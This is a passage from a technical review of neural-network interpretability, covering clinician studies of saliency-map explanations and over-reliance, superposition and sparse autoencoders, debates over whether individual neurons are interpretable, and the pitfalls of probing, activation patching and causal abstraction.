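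Other studies are more favourable to the maps. Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, tracked the eyes of five radiologists. On one measure, Grad-CAM maps matched where the radiologists looked about as well as the radiologists matched one another. Clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps for *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier, and judged that 95 at least partly matched the expected abnormality, while 9 visibly highlighted artefacts. All 100 maps came from correct classifications, so the review doesn't show whether the maps would help anyone catch an error.

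### Trials with clinicians and other users

One test of an explanation is whether it helps people predict a model's outputs. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which people studied a few of a classifier's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new images. People who received maps that marked eye-catching parts of each image but contained no information about the classifier made worse predictions than people who received no explanation. If attribution maps mostly follow bright and sharp-edged objects, as Clark and colleagues found, they could mislead people in the same way.

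*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) summarises two experiments, one with tabular data and one with text, that tested whether explanations improved non-experts' decisions. Showing similar past cases improved overall performance, but highlighting important features did not.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. The median study had ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias. Of the 34 studies that explicitly measured diagnostic decisions, 23 reported a positive effect.

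That count overstates the benefit of explanations, because it includes gains that came from the AI's predictions. In one of the 23, 35 neurosurgeons were 82.5% accurate unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The last increase was not statistically significant, and 31% of the decisions the surgeons changed after seeing the explanation got worse. When 45 emergency physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM maps during routine work, they didn't change their diagnoses.

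Some recent trials find that the explanation itself helps. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy of 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations, where balanced accuracy is the average of their accuracy on diseased and healthy cases. With explanations, 34 of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites work by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists improved more when explanations marked features of the image than when they showed typical examples of a disease.

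*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a rise from 96.7% to 99.9% when three radiologists used Grad-CAM maps. But the radiologists read the same 912 images twice, always first without the maps and then with them, so part of the gain may have come from practice or memory.

### Over-reliance

People often follow wrong advice from a computer even when it comes without an explanation. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

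So far, there is little evidence that heat maps help by exposing a model's mistakes. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, in which a biased model with explanations lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations may not have caused this drop. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) attributes the harm in research of this kind to the biased predictions, which the explanations failed to counteract. Ud Din and colleagues also cite an experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, in which heat maps didn't reduce reliance on wrong suggestions, even though the researchers had drawn the maps by hand.

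Explanations can raise overall accuracy while making errors harder to catch. Suppose an AI is right in 80 cases out of 100, and explanations raise the share of its answers that people accept from 70% to 80%, for right and wrong answers alike. People then accept 64 correct answers instead of 56 but reject only 4 wrong ones instead of 6, so they make the right decision in 68 cases instead of 62.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly on their own and 82.6% with a language model. When they were initially wrong and the model was right, they accepted its answer 34% of the time if it had no supporting citation and 77% if it had one. When they were initially right and the model was wrong, they resisted its answer 92% of the time without a citation but only 35% with one. Answers with citations may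 have differed in other ways, so the citations may not account for the whole difference.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a milder pattern with written explanations, which improved people's decisions overall. People overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). But how much explanations changed people's tendency to follow advice didn't differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so there was no sign that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

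Only six of the studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from an AI's mistakes. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. Both studies that found a benefit made clinicians compare alternatives. One gave 10 clinicians evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed 16 clinicians similar past cases.

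This may be because explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking an answer easier than accepting it blindly, a finding *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* credits to Vasconcelos and colleagues. A similar case with a known diagnosis gives a radiologist something to compare with the patient's X-ray. A highlighted patch of lung shows where to look, but the radiologist still has to diagnose the patient to find out whether the AI is right.

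## Does a network have identifiable internal features?

A heat map shows which part of an image affected a score, but not which property of that part mattered. To find the property, researchers study what the hidden layers compute. Suppose someone claims that a network's wheel feature raised its score for "car". Other researchers can test the claim only if they can find the same wheel feature in the same network. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence determines it uniquely, apart from harmless differences such as the order of a list. Input features meet this standard because they are entries in the data, but researchers dispute whether learned features do.

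### Neurons with several meanings

The simplest candidates for learned features are the hidden units, usually called neurons. In InceptionV1, an early image classifier, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron that responds to seemingly unrelated things like these is called polysemantic. If raising its activation also raises the score for "car", we can't tell from the result which of the things it represents was responsible.

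Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) reviews discouraging evidence about whether individual neurons can be interpreted, though it disputes the usual reading of that evidence. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. In 2023, researchers at the AI company Anthropic rated neurons in a small language model on a scale that went up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

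### More features than neurons

The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. Take a layer with two neurons, so that their activations are the coordinates of a point on a plane. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but three directions can lie 120° apart:

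text = (1, 0)

cat face = (−0.5, 0.87)

car front = (−0.5, −0.87)

A unit in the next layer can check for a feature by multiplying the two activations by that feature's coordinates and adding the products.

| Features present | Activations | Check for text | Check for cat face | Check for car front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| cat face | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
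| text and cat face | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A rectified linear unit turns the negative results into zeros, so the checks are exact when only one feature is present. When two are present, each signal drops by half, and when all three are present, the signals cancel out. The arrangement works only if features are sparse, meaning few occur at once. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons, and spaces of that size contain far more nearly perpendicular directions than dimensions.

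The first neuron has an activation of −0.5 for both a cat face and a car front. Anyone who studied it alone would find it polysemantic, even though the two features produce different patterns of activation across the whole layer.

Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other possible causes, including perpendicular features that don't line up with the neurons. If a two-neuron layer had only two features, with directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), it would have enough dimensions for both, but each neuron would still respond to both features.

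### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions, researchers need a way to find them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give the standard form:

z = σ(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

Here h is the list of activations, and z is a longer list that gives the strength of each dictionary entry, or latent. The function σ keeps the strengths from being negative and makes most of them zero. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one latent, so ĥ is a weighted sum of directions plus a constant. In the version with an L1 penalty, training minimises:

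loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α × Σ zᵢ

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the latents, and α sets the weight of that penalty. A popular alternative, TopK, keeps only the k largest strengths and sets the others to zero.

This loss depends on the activations but not on how the network uses them, so the dictionary with the lowest loss may not match the network's computation. In the two-neuron layer, a captioned picture of a cat produces the activations (0.5, 0.87). A dictionary with the three original directions reproduces this point exactly with strengths of 1 for text and 1 for cat face, at a penalty of 2α. Adding a "captioned cat" entry with direction (0.5, 0.87) reduces the penalty to α, because a single strength of 1 is then enough. If the data contains enough captioned cats, training favours the combined entry, even though the next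 layer checks for text and cat faces separately.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, describe a similar problem seen in language models. A latent for words that start with L may not activate on "lion" because the dictionary has a separate latent for that word. An experimenter who relied on the general latent would wrongly conclude that the network had not detected the first letter.

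### Interpretable latents in random networks

Dictionaries can have tens of thousands of latents, so researchers usually have a language model write a short explanation of each one from passages that activate it. A language model then uses the explanation to predict where the latent activates in other passages, and the accuracy of these predictions is the latent's interpretability score.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested these scores in the way Adebayo and colleagues had tested attribution maps. They trained sparse autoencoders on several Pythia language models, with between 70 million and about 7 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. In many settings, the trained and random models had similar scores. Scores were close to chance only in a control that gave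 each occurrence of a word a new random code, so that the model had no consistent representation of the word.

A random network can produce interpretable latents because its input is already structured. If each word always enters as the same list of numbers, random weights turn it into another consistent list, and a latent that responds only to that word is easy to describe. Consistent with this, Heap and colleagues found that latents from random models tended to activate on only one or a few distinct word pieces, while those from trained models responded to a wider range in later layers. The scores also separated trained from random models better when the models were small. So trained networks contain something that random ones lack, but a high average score isn't evidence of it.

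*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares such results to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis involved many statistical tests with no correction for their number, so it falsely showed brain activity related to the people's emotions. Méloux and colleagues propose that researchers treat an explanation of a network as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and test it against explicit alternatives. They also argue that researchers won't understand the field's false discoveries until they ask whether their questions have identifiable answers.

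### Different seeds, different latents

If a network had one true set of features and sparse autoencoders found it, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should learn the same features. Paulo and Belrose tested this by changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. Latents have no natural order, so the researchers used an algorithm to pair each latent in one autoencoder with one in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. Similarity was the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. They did the pairing twice, first comparing the weights that detect each latent and then the direction each latent adds to the reconstruction. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each case. This allows an angle of up to about 45°, so the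 test is not especially strict.

Two autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, had about 131,000 latents each and shared only 30% of them. Two trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M had about 33,000 latents each and shared 42%. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more autoencoders on Pythia 160M, and about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

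Some of the unmatched latents were interpretable. One was well described as responding to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, but its partner in the other autoencoder responded to fragments of longer words. A single run therefore probably misses many interpretable latents. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses.

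The 30% figure varies with how the autoencoders are built and trained, even for Llama. Overlap fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK ones, and earlier work on smaller dictionaries had found more than 90% of latents shared between seeds. Low overlap also doesn't prove that the network lacks definite features. The loss has many local minima, so each run could be finding a different subset of the same features. Even then, researchers couldn't treat any single dictionary as the full set.

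To see which latents reappear across training runs, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2, an early language model. They compared only the directions used for reconstruction, with the same threshold of 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most latents fell into one of two groups, a larger one that reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller one that reappeared in almost none.

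The stable latents carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next word. Unstable latents activated less than half as often, and many of them responded to spelling or punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the automatic explanations for unstable latents and 11.3% of those for stable latents. The word "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively.

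The unstable latents rarely reappeared individually, but together they covered much the same region of activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that different seeds often lead autoencoders to learn different directions within the same subspace. In a simulation with known features, the autoencoders also recovered the right subspace but not the individual features.

The subspaces on GPT-2 had an effective dimension of 59–65% of the whole space, so some overlap would occur by chance. Better evidence comes from a simple classifier that learned to recognise unstable directions in one run and did almost as well on other runs. An experimenter can therefore hope to replicate a claim about a stable latent, or about the region that the unstable ones share, but a single unstable latent may have no counterpart in the next dictionary.

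### Why the data do not fix the factors

The general problem is easiest to see without a neural network. Suppose that two independent factors, a and b, determine the pictures in a dataset, and that each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. For instance, a might be the size of an object and b its brightness. Now define two new factors:

u = (a + b)/√2

v = (a − b)/√2

The new factors u and v are also independent, with the same normal distribution. Since we can recover a and b from them, they generate exactly the same pictures with the same frequencies. However many unlabelled pictures we collect, we therefore can't tell which pair is the real one. Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that for any set of independent factors with a probability density, normal or not, infinitely many mixed-up sets fit the data equally well.

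Causal claims depend on the choice of factors. If a model's output is a, then b has no effect on it. The same output can also be correctly written as (u + v)/√2, in which case raising either u or v by 1 raises the output by about 0.71.

Further assumptions can single out one set of factors. If a and b are never both nonzero, the data lie on two perpendicular lines, and the mixed factors no longer look as simple as a and b. Sparse autoencoders rely on a similar assumption. That assumption fails when features often occur together, as in the captioned pictures of cats, and Gerasimov and colleagues' simulation shows that it can also fail when many features share a small subspace.

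Researchers can inspect a network's weights and nonlinear functions, which gives them more evidence than a set of pictures would. Suppose two neurons receive sums of 1 and −1. Rectified linear units turn these into activations of 1 and 0. If we instead convert the sums to u and v, apply the same function and convert back, we get 1 and −1. Mixing the neurons therefore changes the computation, which makes the neurons a natural set of coordinates. Language models also have a running total of activations, called the residual stream, to which each layer adds its results. No function acts on its entries one by one in this way, so there is no similar reason to treat them as the right coordinates.

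### The case for returning to neurons

A network's neurons are the same for every researcher, whatever random seed they use for their analysis. If neurons also had clear meanings, researchers could study them directly and avoid many of the problems with dictionaries of learned features. In an essay, Cammarata now argues, as a working hypothesis, that neurons mostly do have clear meanings and that the field misread the evidence for superposition.

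Part of the case for identifiable features comes from Cammarata's return to InceptionV1. Cammarata attributes the network's confusing last layer to flaws in the architecture and to weak tools. When the design was later improved, with model size and training data unchanged, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated things as the superposition hypothesis would suggest.

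The essay also reinterprets the original examples. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car feature that seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, and they thought the network was storing the car there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons. According to the essay, the famous cat-and-car neuron responded to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share.

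For language models, the main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. A neuron's activation in this model can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole". Roughly 90% of poles had one main function (often with small related offshoots), about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata explains many apparent mixtures of functions as the result of gradual growth. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

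Cammarata presents the 90% figure as a rough guide because it depends on how many weak activations an analyst includes and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. These judgements matter because a broad enough description can cover almost any set of examples.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the essay's technical companion, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to rely less on judgement by testing whether descriptions of neurons predict their behaviour. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model in which a router sends each word piece to a few groups of neurons called experts. Descriptions written by AI agents predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would activate in a passage when the alternative was random text. This is an easy comparison, since a description such as "Colorado"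 rules out most random text. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic, but found that most have either a single role or one that matters far more than the others.

Goodfire, where Cammarata and the companion's researchers work, sells interpretability products, so it benefits if customers believe that networks can be interpreted. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. But the essay weakens the case for a method that Goodfire has promoted. In Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, Goodfire's chief executive discusses "breakthrough results" in resolving superposition with sparse autoencoders.

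Some support comes from outside Goodfire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model was active for a prompt about a password-cracking tool and for another about the author of a Gospel. These prompts are unrelated, but the neuron added "John" to the output in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Some neurons may therefore have looked polysemantic because researchers examined only their inputs.

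### What the critics dispute

MIT Technology Review reported several objections to the essay, which *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises. Christopher Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it greatly changes the outlook for the field. Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken the claims too far.

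Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because describing a neuron's main job does not explain how thousands of neurons together produce an answer. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert activations for each word piece raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each word piece rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

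The reply also notes that Goodfire's figure leaves out a set of neurons that is always on. With that set included, Goodfire's model kept about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule, not 7.8%. These results concern how many neurons a model needs, not whether each has one main job. A test of the 90% claim by the same group is still to come.

Even a neuron with a single function may be only part of a learned feature, as with the function-word unit. Shone and Dunlap similarly found that the neurons involved in a fact usually represented related concepts, but that they generally had to change many of them to make the model get the fact wrong. Cammarata considers it an open question how important combinations of neurons are.

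## Can experiments inside the network establish the causal link?

Researchers who identify a feature inside a network, such as a direction that tracks whether a film review is positive, still have to show that the network uses it, because a layer can carry information that later layers don't use.

### Information that is present but unused

The usual tool for finding information in a layer is a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict a property from the layer's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers used probes between 2016 and 2019 to catalogue what language models' activations contain, such as syntactic categories and sentence length. An accurate probe establishes an association, the lowest of Pearl's levels.

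A tiny network from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, shows how little that can mean. It takes one number x, passes it through three hidden units and returns it unchanged:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

A probe can recover x perfectly from h₁, but changing h₁ cannot affect the output because its outgoing weight is 0. A probe on h₃ does equally well, and h₃ carries the whole signal to the output.

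*Whose Effect Is It?* cites a similar case from Konrad and colleagues, who studied a large language model that judges moral questions. A linear probe could recover a question's moral framing from the activations, but that information had no measurable effect on the model's verdicts. A flexible enough probe can also learn the task itself from its training examples, in which case its accuracy reflects the probe more than the network.

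### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, went a step further and asked whether a class score responds to a concept. To test whether stripes matter for "zebra", a user collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side. The sensitivity of class k to the concept, for an image x, is:

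S(x) = ∇hₖ(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the layer's activations, hₖ turns those activations into the score for class k, and v has length 1. S is the rate at which the class score rises as the activations move towards "striped". The method's summary score, TCAV, is the share of images in the class for which S is positive. A TCAV of 0.9 would mean that a tiny move towards "striped" raises the zebra score for 90% of zebra photographs. TCAV doesn't measure the size of the rise, so a concept that barely raises the zebra score for every photograph would still have a TCAV of 1.

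Even a random set of photographs produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with fresh random photographs, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. In two widely used image classifiers, the method confirmed some common-sense links, including red for fire engines and stripes for zebras.

S is correct for a small move along v, as any gradient is, but the claim that v represents stripes is weaker. In Makelov and colleagues' network, h₂ is always 0, so a classifier that separates positive from negative x can give h₂ any weight. The directions (1, 0, 1) and (1, −1, 0) separate the two groups equally well. The output's gradient is (0, 2, 1), so before scaling to length 1 the sensitivity is 1 for the first direction and −2 for the second. Most training procedures would give h₂ a weight of 0 because it never varies, but real photographs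 raise a related problem, because striped things also differ from random things in other ways. When Kim and colleagues trained a vector on photographs of "CEO" and used it to sort pictures of stripes, pinstripes ranked highest. Repeating the training with new random photographs does not remove such associations.

### Ablation, patching and steering

To find out whether a network uses something, researchers change it and rerun the network. An ablation sets a component to zero or to an average value. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations. Activation patching replaces an activation with the value it takes on another input. Makelov and colleagues explain patching with a model that knows where landmarks are:

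1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activation of one component.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but put the stored activation in place of that component's own.
3. Check whether the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris".

If the patch changes the answer, the component carries information about the landmark's location that the rest of the model uses. The result depends on the pair of prompts. A patch from "The Louvre is in" into the Eiffel Tower prompt would leave the answer at "Paris", even if the component carried the location.

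The three-unit network shows how the experiments differ. The input is 1, so the output is normally 1, and the patches come from a run with an input of 3.

| Unit | Probe recovers x | Output with the unit set to 0 | Output with the unit patched | Output with 1 added to the unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| h₂ | no | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| h₃ | yes | 0 | 3 | 2 |

Ablation and patching correctly identify h₃. Steering has its largest effect on h₂, a unit that is never active on real input. A successful steering experiment therefore shows what a direction can make the network do, which is useful for controlling a model but is not evidence that the network normally works that way. Conversely, Joshi and colleagues cite cases where a probe was highly accurate but steering along its direction did not reliably change the model's behaviour.

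### Testing a proposed algorithm

Causal abstraction, a framework developed by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, extends patching from single components to test a complete account of how a network reaches its answer. Researchers write a simple algorithm with named intermediate variables and state which parts of the network correspond to each one. They then change a variable in the algorithm, make the matching change in the network, and compare the outputs.

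A network could compute exclusive-or as "at least one input is on, and not both". For the input (1, 0), the variable "both on" is 0 and the answer is 1. For (1, 1), "both on" is 1. If we run the algorithm on (1, 0) but set "both on" to 1, the answer becomes 0. So if certain neurons hold this variable, copying their activations from the (1, 1) run into the (1, 0) run should also change the network's answer to 0. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network and the algorithm agree. A perfect score means that the network responds to these swaps as though it were running the algorithm.

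The variable may correspond to a direction that spans many neurons rather than to whole neurons. Distributed alignment search, also from Geiger and colleagues, uses gradient descent to find one or a few such directions that pass the test. However, *Whose Effect Is It?* cites a result by Sutter and colleagues that causal abstraction becomes vacuous if the match between variables and activations can be arbitrarily complicated.

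### Attribution scores against measured effects

Researchers can also use interventions to check attribution methods applied to internal features. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, using GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, and one-sentence film reviews labelled positive or negative. They used a sparse autoencoder to convert the layer 7 activations at the last word piece of each sentence into 32,768 latents, then trained two probes to predict the label from these latents. A linear probe was right 76.1% of the time, and a small neural network that used only 116 of the latents was right 73.5%.

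SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input (measured from a baseline) then scored how much each latent contributed to a probe's output. For the linear probe, the three methods' scores are mathematically identical. For the network probe, the pairwise correlations between their rankings ranged from 0.42 to 0.80.

To measure actual effects, Xie and Al-Moubayed increased one latent at a time, turned the result back into GPT-2 activations, and recorded the change in the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. They compared these changes with the scores for all 116 latents.

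| Scores | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, all three methods | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Linear probe, its raw weights | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| Network probe, SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Network probe, integrated gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| Network probe, gradient times input | 0.197 | −0.031 |

An asterisk marks results that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The attribution methods agreed with one another much better than any of them did with the effects. When the researchers repeated the comparison with ten random draws of 20 latents, no result remained significant after correction across all the draws, though samples that small could easily miss a modest correlation.

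The failure on direction is weaker evidence against SHAP than it looks, because the table uses scores averaged over 2,000 sentences. For the linear probe, a latent's average score is its weight times the difference between its mean activation in those sentences and its mean in 100 background sentences. Both sets come from the same collection of reviews, so the difference is mostly sampling noise and its sign is close to arbitrary. Scores for individual sentences are a fairer test. Across 100 sentences, counting only active latents, the correlation between SHAP's scores and the direction of an ablation's effect averaged 0.144 for the linear probe and 0.094 for the network probe. These correlations are weak, though better than those for the averaged scores.

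The scores also explain a probe, whereas the effects are on GPT-2 itself. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose to measure the effects on GPT-2 because people want to understand the language model. But a score could describe the probe perfectly and still fail the test if the probe relied on latents that GPT-2 doesn't use to choose its next word. Three methods that explain the same probe can therefore agree with each other and still be wrong about GPT-2.

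The researchers also built 200 pairs of sentences with a known cause of change. In half of the pairs, they deleted the only sentiment word. In the other half, they added a short clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence. GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction for 77% of the deletions and 70% of the insertions. They then tested whether attribution scores could pick out the latents whose activation had changed, using AUROC, which here is the chance that a changed latent scores higher than an unchanged one. SHAP reached 0.792 for insertions but 0.520 for deletions, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

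Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many latents, and conclude that attribution detects the presence of an influence better than its absence. The position of the edit may also contribute, because the inserted clause always comes at the end of the sentence, where the researchers read the activations, whereas a deleted word could be anywhere. These results come from one small model, one layer, one autoencoder and one task, so they are a reason to be cautious about relying on agreement between methods, but they can't be used to estimate how often attribution fails.

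### When an intervention misleads

Interventions can mislead by producing the unnatural activations that Grant and colleagues described. Ablations can also understate a component's contribution when backup components compensate for its loss. Suppose a component adds 3 to an answer's score, and a backup adds 2 only when that component is off. Ablating the component lowers the score by only 1, a third of its contribution.

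Patching along a direction can also go wrong in a less obvious way. In the three-unit network, take the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. Patching from the input 3 into the input 1 along this direction changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1). The output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, the same as if h₃ had been patched. Yet h₁ has no connection to the output, and h₂ is always 0 on real inputs. The patch works because h₁ differs between the two runs, and patching along the combined direction uses that difference to change h₂, which affects the output. Makelov and colleagues call this activating a dormant pathway. They acknowledge that the labels are somewhat artificial in such a small network, because rotating its hidden coordinates would swap the directions' roles.

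Makelov and colleagues then found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The task was to complete sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, if Mary and John go shopping and John hands over some milk, the model should name Mary as the recipient. Earlier research had traced the model's answer to particular attention heads, some of which pass the position of the repeated name to others. An MLP layer, a block of ordinary neurons, lies between these two groups of heads and seemed to contribute little. The team used distributed alignment search to find a direction in this layer that appeared to carry the position signal, and patched in its value from sentences with the names in the other order.

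| What they patched | Reduction in preference for the right name |
|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% |
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% |

The disconnected part of a direction cannot affect anything later in the model. The MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of its dimensions have no effect on the model. If the model really uses a direction, removing the disconnected part should not change the direction's effect. Removing it destroyed most of the effect in the MLP layer but little of the effect in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds. From this and further tests, Makelov and colleagues concluded that the residual-stream direction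 was faithful to the model's computation. Wu and colleagues replied that effects like the one in the MLP layer can still be meaningful, and that the explanation still lets people predict and control the model. Their argument supports using the direction to steer GPT-2, but it doesn't establish how GPT-2 finds the name unaided.

The table also shows that one direction in the MLP layer had a far larger effect than the whole layer, which is a warning sign. *Whose Effect Is It?* proves that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of patching all of it. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. Training a direction to maximise its effect favours such parts. In one small language model, patching the whole state at the word "cherished" in a film review shifted the model's output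 by about 10% of the effect of swapping the entire review. Patching only a trained direction at the same place shifted it by 86%. When the researchers trained directions to match the network's own effect instead of to produce the largest effect, most of the excess disappeared.

Comparing the effect of patching each learned direction with that of patching the whole state is therefore an easy check, but it measures only the size of an effect. In the three-unit network, patching the misleading direction and patching the whole state both give an output of 3, so the comparison doesn't reveal the problem. In GPT-2, patching the direction that Makelov and colleagues trusted also had a larger effect than patching its whole state, 140.7% versus 123.6%.

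### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even flawless experiments may not single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute exclusive-or. The network was small enough for them to search exhaustively for circuits, meaning subsets of the neurons and connections that still compute exclusive-or when everything else is deleted. They found 85 that reproduced the network's answers perfectly. For each circuit, there were on average about 536 ways to label its neurons as logic gates that fitted their activations.

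Causal abstraction did not establish which algorithm a network used to compute exclusive-or. Méloux and colleagues proposed two algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that responded to interchange interventions as each algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms.

The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of algorithms matched by intervention from 8 to 3,700. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

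The circuit counts are high partly because the test is lenient. Many of the circuits overlap, and reproducing the answers with a circuit in isolation doesn't show what the deleted parts do in the intact network. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they are based on interventions. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should explain why.

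The result of a particular intervention is still unambiguous. If disabling a neuron flips the answer for (1, 0), it does so whichever algorithm a researcher prefers as an explanation. Having several explanations is also acceptable if the aim is to predict or control the network and they all work equally well. But a claim such as "the network first checks whether both inputs are on" is hard to establish, because another account with different intermediate steps may pass the same tests.

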